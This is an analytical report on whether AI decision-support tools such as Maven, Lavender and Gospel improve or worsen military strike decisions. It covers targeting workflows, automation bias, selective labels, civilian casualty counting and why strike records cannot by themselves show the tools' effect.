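# Do AI decision-support tools improve or worsen military strike decisions, and how could one tell?

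## What AI tools do in a strike decision, and what a better decision means

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help officers choose what to attack. An AI decision-support system, or AI tool for short, analyses data and gives a human a detection, a ranking, a recommendation or a draft plan, but leaves the decision to that human. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. By early 2026 every American combatant command held licences for one AI tool, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Israel has reportedly used several in Gaza, and *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (Chatham House, 2026) describes both sides in Ukraine using AI to select targets.

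People disagree about whether officers decide better with AI tools. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes both positions. One is that faster and broader analysis helps officers obey the law of war and spare civilians. The other is that officers come to rely on output that they cannot inspect and that may carry hidden bias. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn that words like "support" and "assist" imply that the software improves the human's work, which is the point in dispute.

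### The targeting cycle

A strike decision is a choice to attack a particular person, object or place, leave it alone, or investigate further. Staffs make this choice through the targeting cycle, a repeating sequence of setting aims, finding, checking, approving and attacking a target, and assessing the result. The American cycle for air strikes is a convenient example because its stages have set hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe it as a 72-hour countdown to the day the aircraft fly.

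Staff spend the first 12 hours turning guidance from higher headquarters into priorities. From 60 to 36 hours before execution, they build the target list, using the AI tools that cause the most argument. Computer-vision models mark particular kinds of objects in satellite and radar images, such as the towed artillery, radars and ships listed in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Each mark comes with a confidence score, as Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* explains, but an image classifier can be wrong even when its score is high. Other software combines the marks with intercepted signals, drone video and written reports, so an analyst can see the evidence about a site on one screen. The analyst or the software then proposes particular sites for attack. These proposals are called target nominations, and nobody has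 approved them yet. Staff rank the nominations, sometimes using a computed order of importance, and send the list forward.

Much of the possible benefit at this stage is clerical. American air planners have kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and copies at different headquarters stop matching. They also keep a no-strike list of places such as schools, as Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to strike it. A single shared database would prevent that error without a sophisticated model, provided somebody keeps it up to date.

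Between 48 and 18 hours before a strike, planners choose a weapon for each target and an aircraft to carry it. Defense One (2026) lists matching munitions to targets as a core function of Maven Smart System, the main American tool. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more doubtful. They do not expect software to choose weapons reliably without experienced people, though they think it is ideally suited to scheduling the aircraft, much as parcel companies schedule deliveries, and useful for gathering facts about available bombs, crews and fuel. The two accounts are compatible because suggesting a weapon is much easier than suggesting one reliably.

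The choice of weapon also largely determines the danger to bystanders, so at this stage staff estimate collateral damage, the incidental civilian harm from an attack on a military target. Software can model the blast and estimate how many people it would reach. The attack must then be judged under the rule of proportionality, which makes it unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The ICRC insists that a human must make this judgement. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, fears that a number on the screen will replace it, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of the same thing.

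AI tools now also assist the military lawyers who advise commanders on strike decisions. Federal News Network describes one that checks the target package (the file of imagery and intelligence on a target) and advises the lawyers, to help catch mistakes about what the target is. Some press accounts say the software behind Maven also evaluates the legal grounds for a strike. Drafting a justification and finding errors are different tasks, and a tool that does one well may do the other poorly.

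The remaining hours go to writing orders. After the strike, analysts assess the damage, and their findings feed the next list.

When separate people handle these steps, each can catch errors that someone earlier missed. The ICRC warns that a tool that merges several steps into one output can leave a person only to approve or reject a finished plan. In that case, the officer still formally makes the decision but is deciding whether to trust the software.

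### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The 72-hour countdown applies to deliberate targets, which planners choose in advance from a list. Dynamic targets, such as an enemy gun that has just opened fire, emerge during operations, too late for the plan, and staff handle them through a separate and much faster process. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* describes how AI increasingly informs target identification, prioritisation and the assessment of collateral effects when artillery returns fire.

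For a deliberate target, the tool mostly gathers information, keeps lists, and ranks and schedules targets, and staff have a day or more to check its work. The main risk is outdated information, such as a database entry that still lists a building as a barracks after its use has changed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a preliminary American assessment pointed to outdated maps after the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

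For a dynamic target, the tool has to help staff detect an object, locate it and pair it with a weapon in range, perhaps within minutes. Misread images and haste become the bigger dangers. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, described a case in Ukraine in which the Americans passed on the position of what they took to be a Russian mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. If they had spent three hours checking, they might well have lost the launcher.

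Dynamic strikes have usually been few because commanders hold only a small number of aircraft on call for them, but that may have changed. Michael Kurilla, who led American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, said his staff built a system able to "dynamically prosecute" over a thousand targets a day, Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. If Kurilla meant "dynamically" in its technical sense, the fast process for dynamic strikes has grown to the scale of the slow process for planned ones, and it is far from obvious that checking has kept up.

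### Maven Smart System, Lavender and Gospel

The data company Palantir builds Maven Smart System for the US government. The platform came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone video. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024 the version at Central Command drew on 179 data sources. Users see a map with detected objects in yellow boxes, and can select an object to compare the aircraft or other units able to strike it by time, distance and fuel. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer questions about the data and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Analysts confirm or reject the detections, and decision-makers choose among the targets. In the workflow that Probasco (2024) observed in *Building the Tech Coalition*,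 the same software then carries the request up the chain of command and the order to the firing unit. Officials credit Maven with helping them hit more than 2,000 targets in the first four days of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). But Chatham House cautioned in March 2026 that outsiders could not tell how far AI tools were shaping the campaign.

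Lavender is an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. According to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*, it uses their social connections, communication patterns and movements. Early in the Gaza war, it reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men. Intelligence officers act on the names. A companion program, "Where's Daddy?", alerts a unit when a man on the target list enters his family home.

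Gospel, also Israeli, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military has described it as software that automatically extracts up-to-date intelligence and gives a human analyst a recommendation. Israeli procedure, as its defenders describe it, then sends the proposal to a "target room" of intelligence officers, engineers and legal advisers, and only a commander can order the attack. But Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from the reported facts that these tools are part of how targets are identified, selected and nominated, and may displace human involvement where the law most needs it. Nadibaidze and colleagues concede that without privileged access it is difficult to establish what role a tool played in a particular use of force. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* adds that Lavender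 and Gospel could both pass a formal legal review, and says the problem is how staffs use them, at great speed and volume. Testing the software alone would not reveal problems in how staffs use it.

### Four outcomes, and two ways to misuse advice

Suppose one knew what was really at the place in question. Every strike decision would then fall into one of four boxes.

| | It is a lawful military target | It is not a lawful military target |
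|---|---|---|
| **Staff attack** | Right strike | Wrong strike |
| **Staff do not attack** | Missed target | Right restraint |

A decision to investigate further belongs in the lower row until somebody attacks. Public debate focuses on wrong strikes, for good reason, but a launcher that officers don't attack may fire on a city the next day. A tool that leads officers to attack on thinner evidence will tend to increase both right and wrong strikes, and one that makes them more cautious will tend to reduce both. A tool can reduce both wrong strikes and missed targets only if it helps officers distinguish the cases in one column from those in the other.

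Much depends on how officers use the advice. Officers show automation bias when they rely on a tool more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing something the tool did not flag. The ICRC notes that this risk is greater when the output fits what the user already expects. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting the tool's advice more than its accuracy warrants, perhaps because of a memorable recent mistake.

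Automation bias and algorithm aversion can each cause both wrong strikes and missed targets. Automation bias leads to a missed target when an officer trusts an empty screen and overlooks a launcher that the software failed to mark. Algorithm aversion leads to a wrong strike when an officer dismisses a correct warning that a building is a clinic. A high approval rate doesn't prove automation bias. Suppose a tool is right 95 times in 100 and officers have no information that would expose the five errors. If they approve all 100 recommendations, they have accepted a risk to civilians that may be indefensible, but they haven't overrated the tool. Automation bias is evident when officers approve errors that a reasonable check would have caught.

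### Five meanings of "better"

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes the aim as "making better decisions faster" (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). "Better" could mean at least five things.

The most basic requirement of a better decision is correct identification, which is all that the table above measures. What counts as correct depends on the categories the model uses. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, working on an early Maven model, found finer distinctions too hard and settled for two classes, people and vehicles. Later models improved, but a model with only those two classes could label every person in a video correctly without helping an officer decide whether the person was a fighter or a child.

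Speed is the most quantified meaning of a better decision. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope firing units will make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a single targeting cell of 20 people, about the size one American corps has used in exercises, made them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Speed matters a great deal when the target is about to move, but less when it is a bunker. ICRC points out that military guidance recognises "tactical patience", or deliberate slowness, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Staff can use the time they save to check a target again or to move on to the next one. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up targeting with no loss of rigour or judgement, but the measurements CSIS gives cover output and staffing, not error rates.

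A third meaning of a better decision is that any civilian harm is proportionate. Bombing a correctly identified target may still be wrong if a family of ten is in the house. A tool's estimate of who is inside can help only if the commander acts on it.

Military effect is whether the strike weakens the enemy's ability to fight. Counting destroyed targets is a poor guide to this, since destroying fifty trucks may matter less than destroying one radar. Strategic effect is whether the strike brings the war's political aims closer, and it may take years to appear. When NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the diplomatic damage far exceeded the damage to the building.

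A tool can improve a decision in one of these senses and worsen it in another. The clearest reported case is "Where's Daddy?", which sends an alert when a listed man has just gone home. The alert makes the bomb more likely to hit the man officers meant to hit, whether or not they were right to list him, but it also times the strike for when his family is probably around him. Dawn describes the resulting strikes as precise against the individual and lethal to others nearby. Someone who counted only how often the intended man died would report an improvement, because that count leaves out the other deaths.

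A good decision is different from a good outcome. Suppose a staff watches a weapons store for two days, sees no civilians and picks a small bomb, but a family takes shelter there ten minutes before impact. The outcome is terrible, but the decision may still have been sound. The reverse case is more misleading for anyone trying to learn from results. If a commander approves an unchecked nomination in seconds and happens to hit a real launcher, the strike is recorded as a success even though the decision was bad.

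In legal inquiries, investigators mainly examine the decision. Gary Corn, a law professor who once helped give legal advice to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system. To answer that, they would need to know what was on the commander's screen, what the staff had checked, and how often the tool had been right before.

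## Why a record of strikes cannot show by itself whether the advice helped

Investigators could have a complete record of every strike in a campaign and still not know what the same officers would have decided without the tool. To judge whether it helped, they would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the officers hadn't used it.

### Two decisions, one of them observed

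Statisticians handle this kind of question with potential outcomes, the results that would follow under each of two conditions when only one can happen. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of this approach for officials who receive machine advice, and that version applies to strikes with little change.

For each candidate target, let D(1) be the decision the staff would make with the tool and D(0) the decision they would make without it. Each equals 1 if they attack and 0 if they don't. Let Y equal 1 if the place is a lawful military target and 0 if it is not. A missed target costs one unit of loss, a wrong strike costs *c* units, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected loss per candidate with the tool is then

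R(1) = P(Y = 1 and D(1) = 0) + *c* × P(Y = 0 and D(1) = 1)

and R(0) is the same expression with D(0) in place of D(1). The tool's effect is R(1) − R(0), and a negative number means it helped. Somebody has to choose *c*, which says how much worse it is to bomb a clinic than to let a launcher go, and no data set can supply it.

For each target, the log records only the decision made with the tool or the one made without it. If the staff assessed a warehouse with the tool switched on, the log contains their decision, D(1), but we can only guess what they would have decided without the tool, D(0).

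The tool also makes no difference wherever D(1) and D(0) are the same, which may be most of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge setting bail saw a computed recommendation in some hearings and not in others. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when the judge saw it and about 70% when the judge did not. Someone who knew only the first figure would greatly overrate the software's influence. Similarly, a report that officers approved 2,000 of a tool's nominations doesn't show how many of those places they would have attacked anyway.

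### Nobody checks the targets that officers spare

If anyone establishes the ground truth about a target (what it really was and who was harmed), they do so mainly at sites that were bombed. Nobody sends a team to a farmhouse that the staff considered striking but left alone. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision itself determines which cases get a label, which here means the ground truth. Bail decisions have the same problem in reverse, since a judge finds out whether a defendant will commit a new crime on release only by releasing him.

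A strike record therefore contains almost no information about targets that officers missed or were right not to strike. Suppose the share of wrong strikes falls from 10% to 5% after officers start using a tool. The record would look the same whether they had become better at telling barracks from clinics or had stopped attacking anything doubtful and let forty launchers escape.

Struck sites that looked similar on file may not show what strikes would have done at the sites that were spared, because the decision-maker may have known things nobody recorded. If an officer spares a compound because a colleague mentioned a wedding there, its file can look just like the file of a compound he bombed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this problem formally. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*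 (2022) discusses the same problem for judges and loan applicants.

Some places, such as hospitals on the no-strike list, have no comparable place in the record of strikes because commanders don't knowingly bomb them. Since the outcome of striking such places is never recorded, a model trained on other cases can only extrapolate to them, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that it may extrapolate wrongly.

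Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the missing labels matter much less if advice is assigned to cases at random. Two groups of equal size would then contain about the same number of lawful targets, so 30 more correct strikes in one group would mean about 30 fewer missed targets, and nobody would need to visit the farmhouse. In a wartime log, the cases with and without advice may not be comparable, because staffs may turn to the tool when the pace is high or the target is hard to find, and both affect how often strikes go wrong.

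The result also requires that one decision not affect the next. But strike decisions compete for the same aircraft and analysts' time, so time saved on one target changes what happens to another.

### Attackers assess their own strikes

Even for places that were hit, reliable information about what was struck is incomplete, because the first assessment usually comes from the force that carried out the strike. If an analyst watching drone video mistakes a family's truck for a militant's, the assessor could watch the truck burn on video from the same camera and record one enemy vehicle destroyed.

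In July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas outside Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. According to the New York Times investigation by Azmat Khan listed on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, they had hit houses.

Corrections to strike records can take a long time. In May 2023, the US military announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader in Syria. According to Airwars (2023), a British group that tracks civilian harm, local rescuers reported the same day that a 60-year-old farmer, Lutfi Hassan Masto, had died alongside his sheep. Central Command conceded a year after the strike that it had misidentified him, according to Cunningham (2024), in *U.S. Central Command finds 2023 U.S. airstrike in Syria killed civilian*. Anyone who calculated an error rate from the original announcement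 would have counted the strike as a success.

Formal investigations are often only slightly better than a first look. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School reviewed 228 American investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Investigators inspected the site in 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*.

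This makes AI tools in particular look better than they are. A tool that picks targets from overhead imagery will tend to do well when strikes are also assessed from overhead imagery, because whatever caused the software's error is likely to mislead the assessor too.

### Nobody outside knows which strikes used AI

Comparing strikes made with and without the tool requires knowing which strikes used it. In February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When reporters asked about AI's role in his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85, according to Airwars' *The first civilian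 confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the targeting technology.

Intelligence records made before a strike may show whether AI contributed to it. Airwars also reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the American military with imagery analysis, created a standard notice for its AI-generated products. If that notice stayed attached to the target file, investigators could separate the strikes that used AI from those that did not. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the number of American strikes aided by Maven's algorithms remains secret, and that Maven's role in a 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, became public only this year. Any earlier comparison would probably have counted that strike among those made without AI.

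Congress seems to know little more. House members Jacobs, Ansari and Crow had to write to the Pentagon to ask what role, if any, AI played in selecting targets in Iran. The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee said they did not have a clear understanding of how AI was being used, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

Sorting errors like this can hide a real effect. Suppose the true wrong-target rate is 5% with the tool and 10% without it, and an analyst has the same number of each kind of strike but mislabels a third of each. The wrong-target rate would then be 6.7% among strikes labeled "AI" and 8.3% among the rest, so the measured gap would be under 2 points instead of the true 5.

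Even perfect records might not help much in showing whether the advice improved strikes in the newest war. Hudson writes in an opinion piece that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If he is right, there are hardly any strikes made without Maven to compare them with.

### Rules, safeguards and enemies change too

If there is no comparison group in the same war, the obvious substitute is the period before the tool was introduced. But that comparison is confounded if something else that affects the result changed at about the same time.

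Somalia is a good example because the dates are known. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly lifted the rule that required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Maven arrived there that December, according to Shabibi. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who then headed American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof "changed dramatically" after the rule was lifted, and that commanders then made strikes they would not have made before. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) reports that American air and ground attacks rose from 13 in 2016 to 38 in 2017, by the count of New America, a Washington think tank. Maven was there for at most the last month of that rise. A later section examines civilian harm before and after it arrived.

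Policy can also reduce the number of strikes while the technology stays in place. The United States carried out 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden and 190 between Trump's return and mid-2026, according to Guardian figures cited in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. The US military had Maven throughout Biden's term.

The Iran war presents a similar problem. The Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the department's programme for reducing civilian harm (Stars and Stripes, 2026), and the Pentagon has also fired its top military lawyers (The Intercept, 2026). If strikes in Iran turn out to have killed more civilians than strikes in earlier campaigns, Maven and the missing safeguards would both be possible causes.

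The enemy also adapts. According to Airwars, decoys, snow and dense foliage hinder Maven. Suppose an army learns that its opponents use software to find its guns, so it hides the real ones under trees and puts wooden ones in the open. Opposing units will hit more wooden guns, whether or not they have the software. Comparing units with and without the tool would miss this harm, because the decoys fool both. A comparison over time might catch it, but would also include the effects of every change in the rules.

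### How many cases a comparison needs

Even a clean comparison would need about 430 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the wrong-target rate from 10% to 5%. This figure comes from the standard formula for comparing two proportions, at the usual 5% significance level. Someone would also have to establish whether each strike hit the wrong target.

The United States had acknowledged only 204 attacks in Somalia between 2007 and early 2020, according to The Intercept. Airwars found reasonably solid evidence of civilian deaths in 31 incidents, including some the United States had not acknowledged. Those 31 are the cases where witnesses spoke up and someone published their accounts, so they aren't a random sample either. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) quotes Shabibi as saying it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's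 role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

Counting deaths instead of wrong strikes makes the statistics less reliable, because a few very deadly strikes dominate the total. According to Task & Purpose, one strike in June 2018 accounted for 12 of the 18 civilian deaths the Pentagon listed when it updated its figures for Syria for 2017 to 2021. If we compared deaths before and after a tool was introduced, the timing of one such strike could easily reverse the result.

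### A lower error rate can come with more wrong strikes

Even without these obstacles, if the truth about every strike were known, people could still disagree about whether the tool helped. In an invented example, a tool halves the wrong-target rate and also lets the staff strike five times as often. If they do, they will make two and a half times as many wrong-target strikes as before, despite the lower rate.

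| | Strikes | Wrong-target rate | Wrong strikes | Right strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| With the tool | 500 | 5% | 25 | 475 |

The rate of wrong strikes has halved, but their number has risen two and a half times. A general could truthfully report the lower rate, and a human rights group could truthfully report the higher number. Whether the tool helped depends on what would have happened to the extra 400 targets without it.

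Perhaps the staff would have attacked them anyway, but more slowly. In that case, they would have made all 500 strikes at the old error rate of 10%, getting 50 wrong, so the tool prevented 25 wrong strikes.

Or perhaps commanders could not wait and would have used cruder means, such as shelling the 400 places on rough coordinates. If 20% of those attacks had been wrong, there would have been 90 wrong strikes in total (10 plus 80), and the tool prevented 65 of them.

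But perhaps nobody would have attacked the extra 400 without the tool. In that case, it added 15 wrong strikes and 385 right ones, and whether it helped depends on *c*. Anyone who thinks a wrong strike is less than about 26 times as bad as a missed target (385 divided by 15) should conclude that the tool did more good than harm. A person who counts only civilians wrongly killed will object to the tool unless the 385 right strikes saved other civilians.

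Real campaigns are now large enough for this to matter. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, according to Klare. Even a wrong-target rate of 1%, far lower than any in the table, would mean about 130 wrong strikes. Without Maven, the United States might have hit those 13,000 targets over six months instead of six weeks, or it might have settled for 3,000. That depends on what commanders wanted and how many staff they could have found, and a strike log doesn't record either.

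Bolduc's account of Somalia comes closest to an answer for any real campaign. He described strikes that would not otherwise have happened, but he attributed them to the new rules, not to software.

### Official and independent counts of the dead

Total harm depends on how many people are wrongly killed as well as how many strikes are wrong, and sources differ widely on the number of deaths. In early 2020, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139. A later Airwars tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists five officially acknowledged deaths and an independent estimate of 91 to 167, or 18 to 33 times as many. By June 2026, according to Al Jazeera, the official count was six and the independent estimate was up to 170.

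AFRICOM and outside monitors roughly agree on how often the United States strikes in Somalia. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports that by September 2026 AFRICOM had counted 84 strikes and New America 88. AFRICOM and the monitors differ over who died, partly because they use different standards of proof. AFRICOM counts a death only if the evidence makes American responsibility more likely than not. Airwars includes a death in its main estimate if two or more credible sources report it and an American strike probably took place nearby, and it lists claims from a single source separately.

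AFRICOM and outsiders also start from different evidence. AFRICOM has intelligence that outsiders never see. But according to The Intercept, researchers who reviewed its handling of 37 reports of civilian casualties from Somalia and Libya found that it had not interviewed any civilian witnesses.

Some of the gap may come from who counts as a civilian. Bolduc told The Intercept that the military treated any man of fighting age as a legitimate target if he was with suspected militants in an area it considered sympathetic to them. A farmer who fits that description is left out of the official civilian count, and the strike that killed him is recorded as right.

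Airwars's count for Somalia is probably much closer to the truth than AFRICOM's, because AFRICOM has done little to hear from witnesses. But independent estimates can also span a wide range. In 2019, Defense One reported that New America estimated 2 to 18 civilian casualties since 2017. Some deaths may never have a clear cause. After fighting around the town of Jamaame in November 2025, a monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths, but its data covered both ground combat and air strikes and could not show who had killed whom.

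An undercount does not distort a before-and-after comparison if the share of deaths counted stays constant. Suppose a tool cuts true civilian deaths from 200 to 100. An official count that includes one death in twenty will fall from 10 to 5, correctly showing that deaths halved. But if the command also starts taking outside reports more seriously and records one death in ten, the count stays at 10 and hides the improvement. If the command stops looking for civilian deaths, the count drops to zero and the tool appears to have eliminated them.

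In 2020, AFRICOM was re-examining old cases in Somalia because of Airwars' findings. But by mid-2026, it no longer shared casualty figures or assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*. Airwars says it has also become harder to tell who carried out a strike, now that other countries such as Turkey work with the Somali government.

There may be no usable official count for Iran. The American commander overseeing the war has said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. On the same day, the inspector general reported that the military had stopped funding a database of civilian harm that could have helped check those reports, according to The Intercept (2026).

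## How advice from a machine could improve or damage a commander's judgement

Most of the argument about AI tools rests on theory, because so few strike records allow a fair comparison. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, finds it plausible that the tools help officers tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and also plausible that they produce vast numbers of bad targets that nobody scrutinises properly. Both could be true of the same staff, because each effect occurs only under some conditions.

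### How a tool could help

The most detailed case for AI tools comes from Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), who study how civilians die. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* draws on about 2,000 incidents that their employer, the American research organisation CNA, has analysed. They report that in about half the cases in Afghanistan, troops had mistaken civilians for the target, whereas the US military had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. More precise bombs do not prevent such mistakes, so Lewis and Ilachinski looked for errors that software might catch.

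Staff may estimate collateral damage from imagery taken weeks before a strike, and no standard tool checks whether anything has changed since. Change detection software would compare the old image with a recent one and flag differences, such as an extra car beside the house. Drone operators often zoom in just before they fire, so they can miss someone walking into the area, which was a leading cause of civilian harm in recent American operations. Software could keep scanning the wider scene. It could also warn operators that the truck on the screen is not the one the drone was following earlier, or highlight a red crescent that they can hardly see through an infrared camera.

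The same examples support the argument about fatigue. Marijan notes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that proponents say AI reduces the mental burden on staff. A program also examines its thousandth image the same way as its first. But software that warns of civilians helps only if false alarms are rare. Suppose civilians walk into 20 of 1,000 strikes, and the software detects them in 18 of those but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other strikes. Only about one in six of its 116 alarms would be real, and crews may well start to ignore them.

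Software could also apply one standard to every nomination, whoever is on shift. Lewis and Ilachinski describe what happened without such a standard in Afghanistan. After commanders restricted air strikes on residential compounds, crews took more care with compounds, but several still struck gatherings of people in the open. Civilian harm fell once new guidance explicitly covered gatherings. Consistency also has a limit, because a program that enforced the original rule would have allowed every strike on a gathering in the open, whereas a varied group of officers would probably have stopped a few.

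In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) gives an example of two further benefits, wider searching and more time for hard cases. In his example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles as too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers who might have dismissed the pattern as noise suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defences, and search radio signals and supply traffic for evidence. They spend less effort assembling a picture of the battlefield and more on working out what it means.

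Pfaff adds the condition that the people, data and software together must suit the environment they work in. A good record on past tasks doesn't guarantee that they do. An analyst can check the software's detection of a tank against the image, but nobody can check a forecast of enemy intentions before the enemy acts.

Commanders may not spend the time a tool saves on the hard cases. Marijan argues that when they measure success by the speed and scale of targeting, the room for deliberation shrinks. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that officers who repeatedly defer to a tool may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. If so, staff will be less skilled at judging the hard cases, even if they have more time for them.

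Lewis and Ilachinski caution that AI suits narrow, well-defined problems, such as whether there is a new vehicle by a house, rather than broad ones, such as whether a commander could achieve the same goal without bombing anything. They also see no military seeking AI tools to spare civilians. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests this may be because people tend to favour systems with clear and striking results. A tool that prevents a strike on a wedding produces no such visible result, unlike one that finds launchers to destroy.

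### How a tool could do damage

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, describes how software can discard alternative targets before an officer sees them. The officer sees one target and can only approve or reject it. Talbert calls this the triage trap. It differs from automation bias, where the officer can still see the alternatives to the software's choice. Scepticism can't solve the triage trap, because even a wary officer can't weigh an option that never reached the screen.

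Talbert saw something similar in a training exercise. Software monitoring a hotel's cameras failed to recognise a role-player who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered. It then ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches elsewhere. An analyst found the man only after another sensor suggested he had left and someone rewound the footage.

Commanders have always relied on filters. An intelligence officer who forwards one target out of ten also decides what the general sees, but the general can ask that officer about the other nine. With software, this is possible only if the designers kept the rejected candidates and gave users a way to see them, so the triage trap depends on a design choice. Talbert wants doctrine to require tools to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even at some loss of speed, but accepts that missile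 defence may leave no time for this. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives some support from outside the military. When tools present hypotheses, people require about as much evidence as they would without AI, whereas tools that recommend an answer can change how much evidence people require without changing measured accuracy.

Proportionality requires a commander to weigh things that have no common unit, such as a family's safety against the destruction of an enemy radar. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, argues that once a tool turns part of this into numbers, officers may weigh the numbers and neglect everything else. The article traces the military's faith in numbers from the Vietnam War, which a later section discusses, to present-day AI.

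The article's clearest example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths that an American commander could accept without asking a superior. The cut-off was meant to send difficult decisions up the chain of command, not to define what was lawful. But with a cut-off of 20, a strike expected to kill 15 civilians can look routine, even if the target is minor and the strike would be unlawful. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018. The article warns that AI tools could strengthen the same anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later judgement towards it.

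The reply is that an officer without a number still makes an estimate, such as "probably not many people inside", which nobody can check afterwards. If a forecast of three deaths is wrong, staff can measure the error and correct for it. But Lewis and Ilachinski found that militaries don't calibrate their collateral damage models against the results of real strikes. The article itself calls for staffs to compare expected with actual harm, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Numbers are much easier to defend if someone checks them later and if officers still consider what the model leaves out. To reduce anchoring, Talbert suggests hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement.

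Pressure to work quickly can lead a crew to skip the check that would have exposed a mistake. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. Nothing forced the crew to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the figures were children. A crew with forty more target nominations waiting might not have moved. The harm occurs when headquarters sets the pace, since a target that is about to fire leaves little time with or without software. In that case, faster software could help by finding the second camera angle sooner.

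Staff may also skip a check because they think the tool has done it. Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations center. Shereshevsky objects that legal scholars often assume this deference without evidence and overlook algorithm aversion, which may be strong when lives are at stake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) likewise reports little behavioural research on the subject in military settings. A later section of this report covers the experiments that exist.

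The last mechanism is the faster discovery of lawful targets, which can increase destruction even when no one makes a mistake. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany point out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and strike everything. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI tool finds 50 in a day. If the army strikes every target it finds, destruction rises enormously without any formal violation of the law.

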